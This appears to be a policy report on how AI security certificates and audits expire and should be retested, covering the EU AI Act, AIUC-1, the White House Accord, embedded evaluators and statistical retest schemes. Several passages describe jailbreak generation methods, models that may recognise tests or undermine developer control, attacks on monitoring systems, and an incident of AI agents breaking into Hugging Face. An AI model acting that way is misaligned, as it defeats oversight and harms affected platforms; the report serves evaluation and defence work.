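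The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. The researcher who worked with the model was not a lattice expert and mostly gave project management advice. The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's estimates of the computation needed to recover a key.

| Version | Before the attack | After the attack | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
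| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | about 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^106 times |

HAWK-256 is a weakened version that the designers offered as a practice target. Anthropic's program recovers one of its keys in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The two larger versions, proposed for real use, are still impractical to attack. But restoring their original security would mean doubling the key size, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The withdrawal was less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June.

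HAWK had in effect been through a frozen-product test. The weakness was there throughout the review, but attackers became better able to find it. Suppose experts attack a scheme for 100 months and fail every time. If each month had the same independent chance of success, that chance is probably below 3%, because at 3% they would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Like any estimate based on past resistance, this one applies only to attackers with similar skills and tools.

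Anthropic writes that within one year, language models went from being unable to break the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. A twelve-month certificate could span a jump of that size. Antivirus certificates carry the same risk, since malware writers can use AI too.

Past resistance to attack is still some evidence of security, especially if reviewers look at how close the failed attacks came. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". A human reached results similar to the AI model's later the same week. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks too few people have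 studied the problems behind such schemes for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

AES, the encryption standard that NIST adopted in 2001, has had far more scrutiny than HAWK and has held up much better. The same model sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack is still far from practical, and it does not work on full AES. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that resistance to attack is better evidence of security when many capable people have tried for decades to break the same thing. AI safeguards are more like HAWK, or worse off, because developers replace them so often that no version gets decades of scrutiny.

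### Sixty years of security standards

Antivirus testing is one branch of a longer effort to certify secure computers. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, wrote a history of that effort for Microsoft to draw lessons for AI. His account, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, begins in the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time. Defence and intelligence customers needed to keep ordinary users away from classified data. Many experts thought the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker writes that this is still the closest thing to an answer, but "at best a partial success".

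The US Defense Department's Orange Book of 1985 was an early attempt to sort computer systems into levels of security. It was meant to help government buyers and might have benefited the whole industry. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, says that never happened because testing was expensive, a few laboratories controlled it, and the levels did not suit civilian buyers. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, describes how NIST tried to set federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s, then reversed course, and how its recent frameworks are voluntary and avoid concrete measures. Choi blames this failure on difficulties in software development that still exist.

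In one way, this history is a better guide to AI than antivirus testing, because the threat on those shared computers came from the system's own users, as it does with jailbreaks. It also supports a lesson from the WildList, whose exclusion of trojans was an early design choice. In Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which summarises Baker's study and seven others, Baker says that such choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment, and the experts agreed that they are hard to undo.

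But the Orange Book's failure also weakens the comparison, because Schneier's explanation for it doesn't involve attackers adapting. An AI certificate could fail in the same way, by costing too much or measuring the wrong thing, even if its claims stayed true.

Microsoft's summary says that no analogy fits AI perfectly. It contrasts cybersecurity, where tests are often used to reveal risks, with fields such as aviation and medicine, where products must pass strict tests before release. Strict tests give stronger assurance but are slow to adapt. Microsoft has an interest in the more flexible approach because strict tests would apply to its own products, but slowness is still a drawback when attackers can change their methods within days.

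Others are more confident that AI policy can borrow from cybersecurity. In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025) use the field as evidence that regulation can encourage innovation. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* argues that developers can adapt the field's methods for managing risk at each stage of a product's life, though the methods need further work to fit advanced AI. Some companies are already applying the field's product testing to AI. SecurityBrief UK reports that a company using the name NSS Labs has developed a repeatable way to test AI guardrails, with help from the security vendor F5. Both companies stand to gain if customers demand such tests.

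Martin sees an advantage in setting AI standards early, because people built the internet without security in mind. If Baker is right, though, standards written now could tie certifiers to today's jailbreaks for years. Martin's advice would reduce that risk. He suggests letting standards and tests take an organisation 80 or 90% of the way, then using judgement to find the important things they leave out.

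## What do current AI certificates and audit rules say about expiry and retesting?

An AI certificate can go out of date because the product changes or because attackers find new methods. Most current rules deal mainly with product changes. Few contain a *retest trigger* (an event that makes a new test compulsory) for new attack methods.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies people by their faces. Independent assessors called notified bodies can certify these systems. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and up to four years for AI on the Act's own list of high-risk uses. The notified body can renew the certificate after reassessing the system.

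Most systems on that list will never have a certificate. Their providers (the companies that put them on the market) will instead declare that the systems comply, and those declarations have no expiry date. Article 43 allows providers to assess their own systems for hiring, credit scoring and nearly every other listed use. Biometric systems are the main exception, but even their providers can avoid an outside assessor by following the EU's official standards in full.

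Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which means a change in what the system is for, or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in advance don't count. Replacing the underlying model could well qualify, but a new jailbreak does not, because it doesn't change the system itself.

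The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate them, and providers to monitor their systems after release. If a notified body finds that a certified system no longer complies, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. The body also audits the provider's quality procedures periodically and may run further tests on the AI during those audits, but the Act doesn't require these tests or set a schedule for trying new attacks.

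The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Amendments in 2026 delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A four-year certificate issued on 2 December 2027 could remain valid until December 2031.

The large models behind chatbots come under separate rules, which involve no certificates. Developers of the most powerful models must test them against attacks. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 comes closer to triggering retests when new threats appear. Developers who sign it promise to update their safety report on a model if new developments seriously undermine its earlier evaluations. They also promise to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, so customers receive nothing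 like a certificate.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including products that contain AI, such as household robots and assistants that people install on their computers. It generally doesn't cover chatbots that people use only through a website. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's, and the AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies.

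Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer or an outside body assesses a product once, when it goes on the market, and again only after a substantial modification. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) calls this assessment "a point-in-time gate". Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI agents make this kind of assessment obsolete, because they can find a hidden flaw in a product a week after certification for about $100 per attempt. He cites a study of 3,549 software flaws and the programs that exploit them. The median time between a flaw being announced and being exploited fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. But the study covers only flaws that have an exploit, so it probably makes the typical flaw look more urgent than it is. Mayoral-Vilches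 works for Alias Robotics, which develops automated defences of the kind he recommends.

The Act requires manufacturers to keep testing their products and fixing flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, so it is less static than this criticism suggests. These duties may protect customers better than a second certificate would, but they don't give customers a new independent result or require the tests to use new attacks.

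### A certificate for the company, not the model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether a company has made someone responsible for AI risks, assesses those risks regularly and acts on what it finds. Under the general rules for certifying management systems, certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year and a full one before renewal. Certifiers can also make extra visits after a complaint or a major change.

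None of these audits requires anyone to attack a model. A company could replace every model it uses and still be entitled to its certificate, because the certificate covers its procedures. Good procedures make it more likely that someone will notice a new jailbreak and respond, but a company can follow them carefully and still sell a chatbot that an expert can break in ten minutes.

### AIUC-1 and AILuminate

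AIUC-1, the certificate that Intercom's Fin holds, requires technical tests at least every three months, the shortest cycle of these schemes. AIUC, the start-up behind the certificate, and the American accountants' association AICPA now offer it together with SOC 2, a common audit of how companies protect data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the package's quarterly tests as a step towards more rigorous assessments. Her company, Schellman, sells such audits.

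Testers who repeat the same scenarios every quarter could miss a jailbreak invented since the last test. AIUC has advised financial regulators that a change in threats should lead to reassessment. That would solve this problem if the certificate's rules required reassessment and named someone to decide when threats had changed enough to require it.

MLCommons' AILuminate grades are benchmark results, not strictly certificates. Each grade applies to one version of a chatbot and one version of the benchmark, and appears to have no expiry date. The main grade is based on ordinary harmful requests. In a separate MLCommons jailbreak test, most models dropped at least one grade under attack.

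The grades are also relative. "Good" means a chatbot gives roughly 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a reference system, which MLCommons built from openly available models of 2024. If ordinary models become safer, an old grade of Good will be relative to a standard that most competitors have surpassed.

### The White House Accord

The main American arrangement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight in the two-page text:

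1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors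 may therefore start work a month before the companies have the standards they are supposed to audit.

The auditors also have no date by which they must finish, as Stan points out, and the published commitments set no interval between audits. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". This wording suggests continuing work, but a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor for a single review.

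The purpose of the audits is loosely defined too. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A company that intended little protection against jailbreaks could easily pass. Desai objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour. Her firm would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but her objection is sound. The Accord also lacks a published pass mark, which the VB100 certificate had.

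A June 2026 executive order created another voluntary check. Newsday reports that the order lets the federal government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. This could find weaknesses before the public is exposed to them, but attackers will have had much more time with the model a year later.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it covers | How long it lasts | What triggers a retest | Are new attacks required? |
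|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act certificate | A high-risk AI system | Up to 4 or 5 years, renewable | Substantial modification or renewal | No, but the assessor may run extra tests |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A product that contains software | No general expiry date | Substantial modification | Regular tests required, new attacks not specified |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Usually 3 years | Yearly audits of the company | No |
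| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | 12 months | Tests at least every 3 months | The schedule alone does not ensure it |
| AILuminate | One chatbot's result on one benchmark version | No apparent expiry date | None apparent | No |
| White House Accord | A company's controls on its most advanced models | No certificate | No interval set | Not specified |

The AI Act allows the longest gap between when a certificate's evidence goes out of date and when the certificate expires. Suppose a notified body certifies a face-recognition system in December 2027 for four years, and three months later someone discovers a way to fool it. Article 43 doesn't require a new assessment, because the provider hasn't modified the system. The provider must correct the system if it has reason to think it no longer complies, and the notified body can withdraw the certificate. But someone has to tell them about the attack first,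 and the people using it have no reason to report it.

Testing more often would help, provided that testers used new attacks. If an attack appears at a random time, the next scheduled test is on average half an interval away. That is six or seven weeks for quarterly tests, six months for yearly tests and two years for tests every four years.

If every change required a retest, developers might put off repairs, leaving users exposed to attacks the developers already knew how to stop. The EU rules partly avoid this problem by exempting changes planned in advance and, under the Cyber Resilience Act, most ordinary security updates.

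### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, where they can find problems that a test of the finished product would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons. A model can do serious harm inside the company before its release, the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, and the model may recognise a test. An outsider with only the finished model can do little about any of these problems. Apollo Research evaluates AI models for a living, so it would gain from wider access.

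*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to have independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising the same.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the agreement allows Apollo to explain publicly what limited its work.

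The terms for Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, are unusually well documented. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out:

- **Access:** For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides.
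- **Independence:** Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve the staff.
- **Publication:** Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these affected its conclusions.
- **Internal models:** Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

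The restriction on internal models matters because Apollo Research considers their use inside companies one of the most dangerous stages. If Transluce finds a serious problem in such a model, the board committee will learn of it, but the public may not. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This protects users, but some published findings will describe a system that has already changed.

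NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He adds that OpenAI presents the programme as keeping its commitments under the White House Accord, which he finds plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the Accord, at least at first, with pilots that last a few weeks or months.

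A buyer can rely on a certificate without reading the evidence. Embedded evaluators instead report what they found and under what conditions, and leave readers to judge. They apply no common pass mark and may not examine the version a customer uses.

Assessment reports can disclose more about their limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its exact period as 16 February to 16 March. It also states whether the companies removed anything important to its conclusions.

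METR (2026) also reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models could automate AI research with catastrophic results. Anthropic's argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it no longer covered all of Anthropic's models once the company had a more capable one, regardless of the report's date. METR promised a further review if changes to the public version affected its opinion. This provides for a retest when the argument changes, but not when attackers' methods change.

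### Days instead of weeks

Retesting rules work only if testers have enough time and access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had only days to study a new model before its release, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model, which limits how many requests they can send.

A daily limit on test attempts makes rare failures easy to miss. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts and testers are limited to 2,000 attempts a day. A tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in fifteen days, but only a 55% chance in four. If testers find no failures, the certificate or report should state how many attempts they made, because otherwise readers can't distinguish the shorter test from the longer one.

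Testers have little power to demand more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Antivirus laboratories could buy a product and test it without the vendor's help, unless the licence forbade it, but AI testers can't buy a model before its release.

New attacks can also be expensive. A company asked EquiStamp, which evaluates AI models, to build a harder hacking test from serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. The testers should then report the flaws so that the software's makers can fix them, but the testers would then need to find or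 buy new ones for the next test.

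## How would a continuously refreshed certificate work, and what could it not show?

Most current AI certificates stay valid until a fixed date unless the product changes. A continuously refreshed certificate would stay valid only while recent tests using recent attacks supported it. No current scheme requires all of this, but researchers have described most of the parts.

### Proposals for keeping certificates current

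*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check different things at different intervals, because those things change at different speeds.

| What auditors check | How it changes | When they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, readiness for incidents | Slowly | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | In separate events | After each event |
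| The live service's behaviour and settings, and how people use it | Constantly | All the time, with automated monitoring |

Each certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the model to users. If a condition stopped being true, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. These examples all concern the product, so a new jailbreak would affect the certificate only if it also listed a condition such as "no known universal jailbreak". Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no agreement on how large a change should force a retest. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies or sell certificates, including Apollo Research, METR and AIUC.

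Mayoral-Vilches, who thinks AI agents have made one-off assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act obsolete, would go further. Certifiers would attest that a product was enrolled in continuous defence, meaning that an AI agent kept attacking it with current methods and fixing the flaws it found, rather than that the product had no known exploitable flaws on a certain day. Regulators would also keep an up-to-date description of what attackers can do and reopen assessments when those abilities changed materially, which would supply the retest trigger that most current rules lack.

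His main evidence comes from two robots. An attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives against a humanoid and 75% against a lawn mower, but 14% and 8% when an automated defender, the Robot Immune System, was installed. His employer, Alias Robotics, sells that defender, and he is the paper's only author. An earlier experiment he cites is less favourable. In 23 contests between AI agents, the defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws and the attackers got into 28.3% of the systems. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep services running and stop every intrusion.

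Like ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate of enrolment describes a process, so a buyer would know that a defender was running but not how many attacks it stopped. Enrolment would be more useful as one condition of a certificate that also stated a measured protection rate. Mayoral-Vilches himself warns that a defending agent gives attackers another target and that people still have to supervise it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends testing a system again after a significant change to it, such as a connection to new tools, and after outside developments, such as a new way to bypass safeguards. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* adds that developers should plan regular reassessments from the start, because new jailbreaks will appear even if the safeguards are strong enough at release.

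But in *Early lessons* the Institute also thought the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. This is a good objection to a certificate that simply declares a chatbot safe, but a weaker one to a certificate that gives a protection rate for a named version against a described set of attacks in a particular month.

### The working parts

A refreshed certificate needs a test set that stays secret and keeps changing. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that researchers kept using intrusion-detection data from the early 1990s for over a decade, although it was obsolete within two years of release. The paper also hypothesizes that a model can gain from practising a benchmark's format even if it never sees the questions, so certifiers should vary the format too. A survey of AI testing, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*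 (2025), recommends hiding or rotating test items and logging all access to them. When models score above 90% with little variation, the test should become practice material.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), from Microsoft researchers, describes a way to generate new attacks automatically, without much labour. Existing attack programs produce a large pool of prompts by attacking a few development models, and a selection program keeps an effective subset. Every model under test then receives the same prompts, which makes the scores comparable. The selected prompts also worked on 13 models that were not used to build the set. But because the method starts from existing attack programs, it mostly produces new examples of familiar attacks. It can therefore keep a measurement of *k*, protection against familiar kinds of attack, up to date, but is much less useful for measuring *n*, protection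 against unfamiliar ones.

Measuring *n* takes people who are paid to invent attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could organise this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Before release, a team of testers tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. The team keeps testing after release and looks for new methods on social media and black markets. The developer pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, and buys one on the black market if it costs less than a novice criminal might pay. Certifiers would need their own testers or a right to see everything the developer's testers find.

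The certifier also has to know whether customers still get the version it tested. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes giving each test result an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on, such as the model, the standing instructions and the tools. A change to one part would then affect only the results that depend on it.

| How much the result depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
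|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Result no longer valid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Barely | No effect | No effect | Review |

This would spare developers a full retest after every repair. However, Srivastava, an independent researcher, has not tried the scheme on a real system. The scheme also has no rule for many small patches that add up to a large change. The listed parts all belong to the product, so a new attack would have to be a separate trigger. The certifier could look for undeclared changes by comparing the live service's answers with earlier ones, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did.

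Tests will miss some failures, so the developer should have to report serious incidents by a deadline, and the certifier needs a way for outsiders to report them too. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes letting the issuer suspend or revoke a certificate if a serious incident occurs, evidence turns out to be wrong, the system changes beyond its approved scope, or regulators change the threshold. The issuer would record each revocation in a public log that outsiders could check for tampering, so insurers, regulators and customers would all see the same status.

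Every retest also needs a limit on false alarms, so that a developer can't pass by making the chatbot refuse more.

### One certificate, worked through

Suppose a certifier examines how well a chatbot resists requests for help with cyberattacks. The certificate names the tested version and states a protection rate of at least 95%, with false alarms on at most 2% of harmless requests. The certifier could run the scheme as follows:

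1. It keeps a hidden pool of several thousand attacks. Each month it adds attacks newly seen in use and retires the ones it has already used.
2. It draws 300 attacks at random, mixes them with 1,000 harmless requests, and sends them to the chatbot.
3. It pays expert testers to spend a fixed number of hours looking for a universal jailbreak.
4. It publishes the results, including the number of attempts and the hours spent.
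5. It checks every day that the live service still behaves like the certified version.
6. It retests by a set date, or sooner after a trigger. If the product fails, or the date passes without a test, it publicly suspends the certificate.

If all 300 attacks fail, the true attack success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The certifier can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

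Srivastava uses a stricter convention, a two-sided interval, which gives an upper bound of 1.2% for 300 tests. In an invented example, Srivastava's testers try 25 times to make a customer-service agent pay a refund above its limit, and fail every time. The upper bound is 13.7%, so the result cannot support a claim that the agent's failure rate is below 10%. If 60 attempts had all failed, the bound would be 6.0%. A certificate should state which convention it uses, because the same data can meet a threshold under one convention but not the other.

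The 1% bound applies only to attacks like those in the pool. If a tenth of the attacks in use are of other kinds, and the certifier knows nothing about how the chatbot handles them, the overall success rate could be almost 11%. The bound also assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If the 300 attacks were 30 variants of each of ten techniques, and the variants of each technique succeeded or failed together, the certifier would have only ten independent results, and the bound would be 26%.

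With a small test, a certifier can also wrongly suspend a good product. To be 95% confident that the protection rate is above 95%, the certifier can allow at most eight of the 300 attacks to succeed. A chatbot with a true protection rate of 97% would fail slightly over half the time. With 1,000 attacks, the limit would be 38, and the same chatbot would pass about 94% of the time.

### When is the next test due?

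In the earlier model of decay, the protection rate is *k* − *q*(*k* − *n*), where *q* is the share of current attacks that the test set does not represent. Let *F* be the lowest acceptable protection rate and *g* the amount by which *q* grows each month. If *q* starts at zero, protection reaches the floor after this many months:

*T* = (*k* − *F*) / [*g*(*k* − *n*)]

If *k* is 0.99, *n* is 0.55, the floor is 0.95 and *q* grows by 0.05 a month, *T* is 0.04 / 0.022, or about 1.8 months. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

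| Assumption | Months until protection reaches the floor |
|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.8 |
| *q* grows by 0.02 a month | 4.5 |
| *q* grows by 0.10 a month | 0.9 |
| *n* is 0.80 | 4.2 |
| *n* is 0.30 | 1.2 |
| *k* is 0.97 | 1.0 |
| The floor is 0.90 | 4.1 |
| The floor is 0.985 | 0.2 (about a week) |
| *q* is already 0.05 on the day of the test | 0.8 |

No single testing interval suits every product. A developer can lengthen its interval by improving *n*, and if *n* were 0.95 or higher, protection would never fall below the original floor. The strictest floor in the table requires almost constant testing but still lets through 1.5% of attacks, which would be far too many if the attacks sought help with biological weapons.

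With quarterly tests, the starting example's protection rate would fall to 92.4% by the next test. Even a test after 1.8 months would be late, because testing and repairs take time. Clymer and colleagues therefore forecast the risk a month ahead, assuming the developer needs a month to respond. The UK Institute estimated that tests with some manual work take one to two weeks. If the testers need two weeks and the developer a month, the next test has to begin about eleven days after the last one.

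Repairs made during the interval would extend it. In the starting example, a developer that learned each month to stop at least 55% of the outstanding new attacks as reliably as familiar ones would stay above the floor indefinitely. The certifier would still have to test whether the repairs worked.

The formula assumes steady growth, but attackers progress in jumps. If a newly published jailbreak made up a tenth of all attacks the next day, the protection rate would drop to 94.6%. The calculated date should therefore be the latest date for a retest, and events like this should trigger an earlier one.

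These inputs are illustrative, and the growth in *q* is invented. A certifier could estimate *n* for a chatbot by running the certified version against each month's newly added attacks, as in a frozen-product test. Estimating *g* would also require the developer's data on attacks in use. A new scheme should probably start with short intervals and lengthen them if the first few months of data support longer ones.

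### Objections to frequent retesting

Retesting every 1.8 months would mean six or seven retests and about 2,000 fresh attacks a year. FAR.AI put the cost of breaking the strongest models at more than $14,000, so repeating a search that expensive each time would cost roughly $93,000 a year. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. Many start-ups build on the same few models, so certifiers could test each model once, share the results, and test only the filters, instructions and tools that each company adds.

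To save money, the UK Institute starts with automated tests, which take a few days, and brings in experts when the results look worrying. This works if the automated tests give early warning, but tests built from familiar attacks might give none when someone invents a new technique. The Institute lists missed warnings of this kind as an open question. Some expert testing should therefore happen on a schedule, whatever the automated results.

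Attacks also leak to the developer, whose servers receive every test prompt. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments in which the developer cannot see the prompts and the auditor cannot copy the model. Anthropic and the UK Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Until such systems work at full scale, it is safest to assume that the developer has seen any attack the certifier has used. The certifier can then stop scoring with those attacks and give them to the developer, who can fix the weaknesses they exposed.

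Changing the attacks makes scores harder to compare over time, as with Emsisoft's VB100 results. The certifier can solve this by also running the old version of the product on the new test set. Suppose the old version scored 97% on the old attacks and 90% on the new ones, while the new version scores 94% on the new ones. The new attacks lowered the old version's score by seven points, and the update recovered four of them. Reporting only the drop from 97% to 94% would hide that improvement. This method requires the developer to keep the old version available.

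Developers can also patch the exact attacks that succeeded without fixing the underlying weakness. Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence, and for serious risks wants someone other than the repair team to check it. A certifier could withhold some of the successful attacks to test whether the repair works beyond the ones the developer saw. Suppose 40 variants of a technique work, and the certifier gives the developer 20. If the repair stops all 20 but only five of the others, it was narrow. Withholding attacks leaves users exposed to known flaws for longer, so the certifier should retest quickly and then disclose the rest. It should not withhold anything that could cause grave harm.

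### What if the developer won't cooperate?

Access is the hardest problem to solve through the certificate's design, because a certifier can't test a model's internal systems without the developer's permission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

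Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the companies continuously, under terms agreed in advance, and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Where continuous work isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. They also discuss unannounced visits, which would give a company less time to prepare.

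A short expiry date gives developers more reason to accept retests. If a developer blocks one, its certificate lapses, and customers can see that it has. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason. But the public would still be exposed to the uncertified product, and a company can decide it is better off without a certificate, as several security vendors decided about MITRE's tests. Legal duties would make opting out harder. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law that requires large developers of advanced AI to hire an independent auditor every year, although that audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements.

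Frequent retesting could make certifiers less independent. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may hope for repeat work even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. A certifier that a developer pays seven times a year has more to lose by suspending the certificate than one that is paid once. They call for payment models that don't leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns the certifiers.

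### An attacker who waits for the certificate

All these designs assume that a product behaves much the same during tests as between them. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves how much harm is possible when an attacker exploits a difference between the two. The model itself need not be deceptive, since the attacker might be an outsider who can alter what an AI agent reads from its tools.

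Let *N* be the total number of trials, meaning tasks the system performs during and after the assessment. Let *S* be the trial at which the certifier issues the certificate, and *v* the chance of a harmful event in each trial when the attacker is active. The attacker does nothing until trial *S* and attacks in every trial afterwards. The expected number of harmful events after certification is:

*v* × E[(*N* − *S*)⁺]

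The plus sign means negative values count as zero, so a system that is never certified adds nothing. E is the average over the trials at which certification might happen. If *v* is 0.05, *N* is 1,000 and *S* is always 200, the result is 0.05 × 800, or 40 events.

The proof is that, until it issues the certificate, the certifier sees exactly what an unattacked system would have shown, so it certifies at the same point. Each remaining trial then carries a risk of *v*. If an unattacked system would have had a harmful event in 1% of trials, eight of the 40 harmful events would have happened anyway and the attacker caused the other 32.

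If a certificate permits 800 unchecked trials, the attacker can expect to cause 40 events in them, no matter when the certificate was issued. Certifying at trial 900 instead of 200 would cut the expected number of events to five only if use stopped at the original 1,000 trials, but people certify a system in order to use it afterwards. Singh shows that every certifier that reliably passes unattacked systems faces this limit, even if its tests are harder or chosen at random. For example, if a certifier passes 95% of unattacked systems, the attacker can cause at least 800 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 30, extra events on average.

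The result depends on these assumptions:

- The attacker can see when the certificate is issued.
- Nobody can revoke the certificate, and nobody inspects the system afterwards.
- While the attacker is inactive, everything the certifier observes looks just as it would without an attacker.
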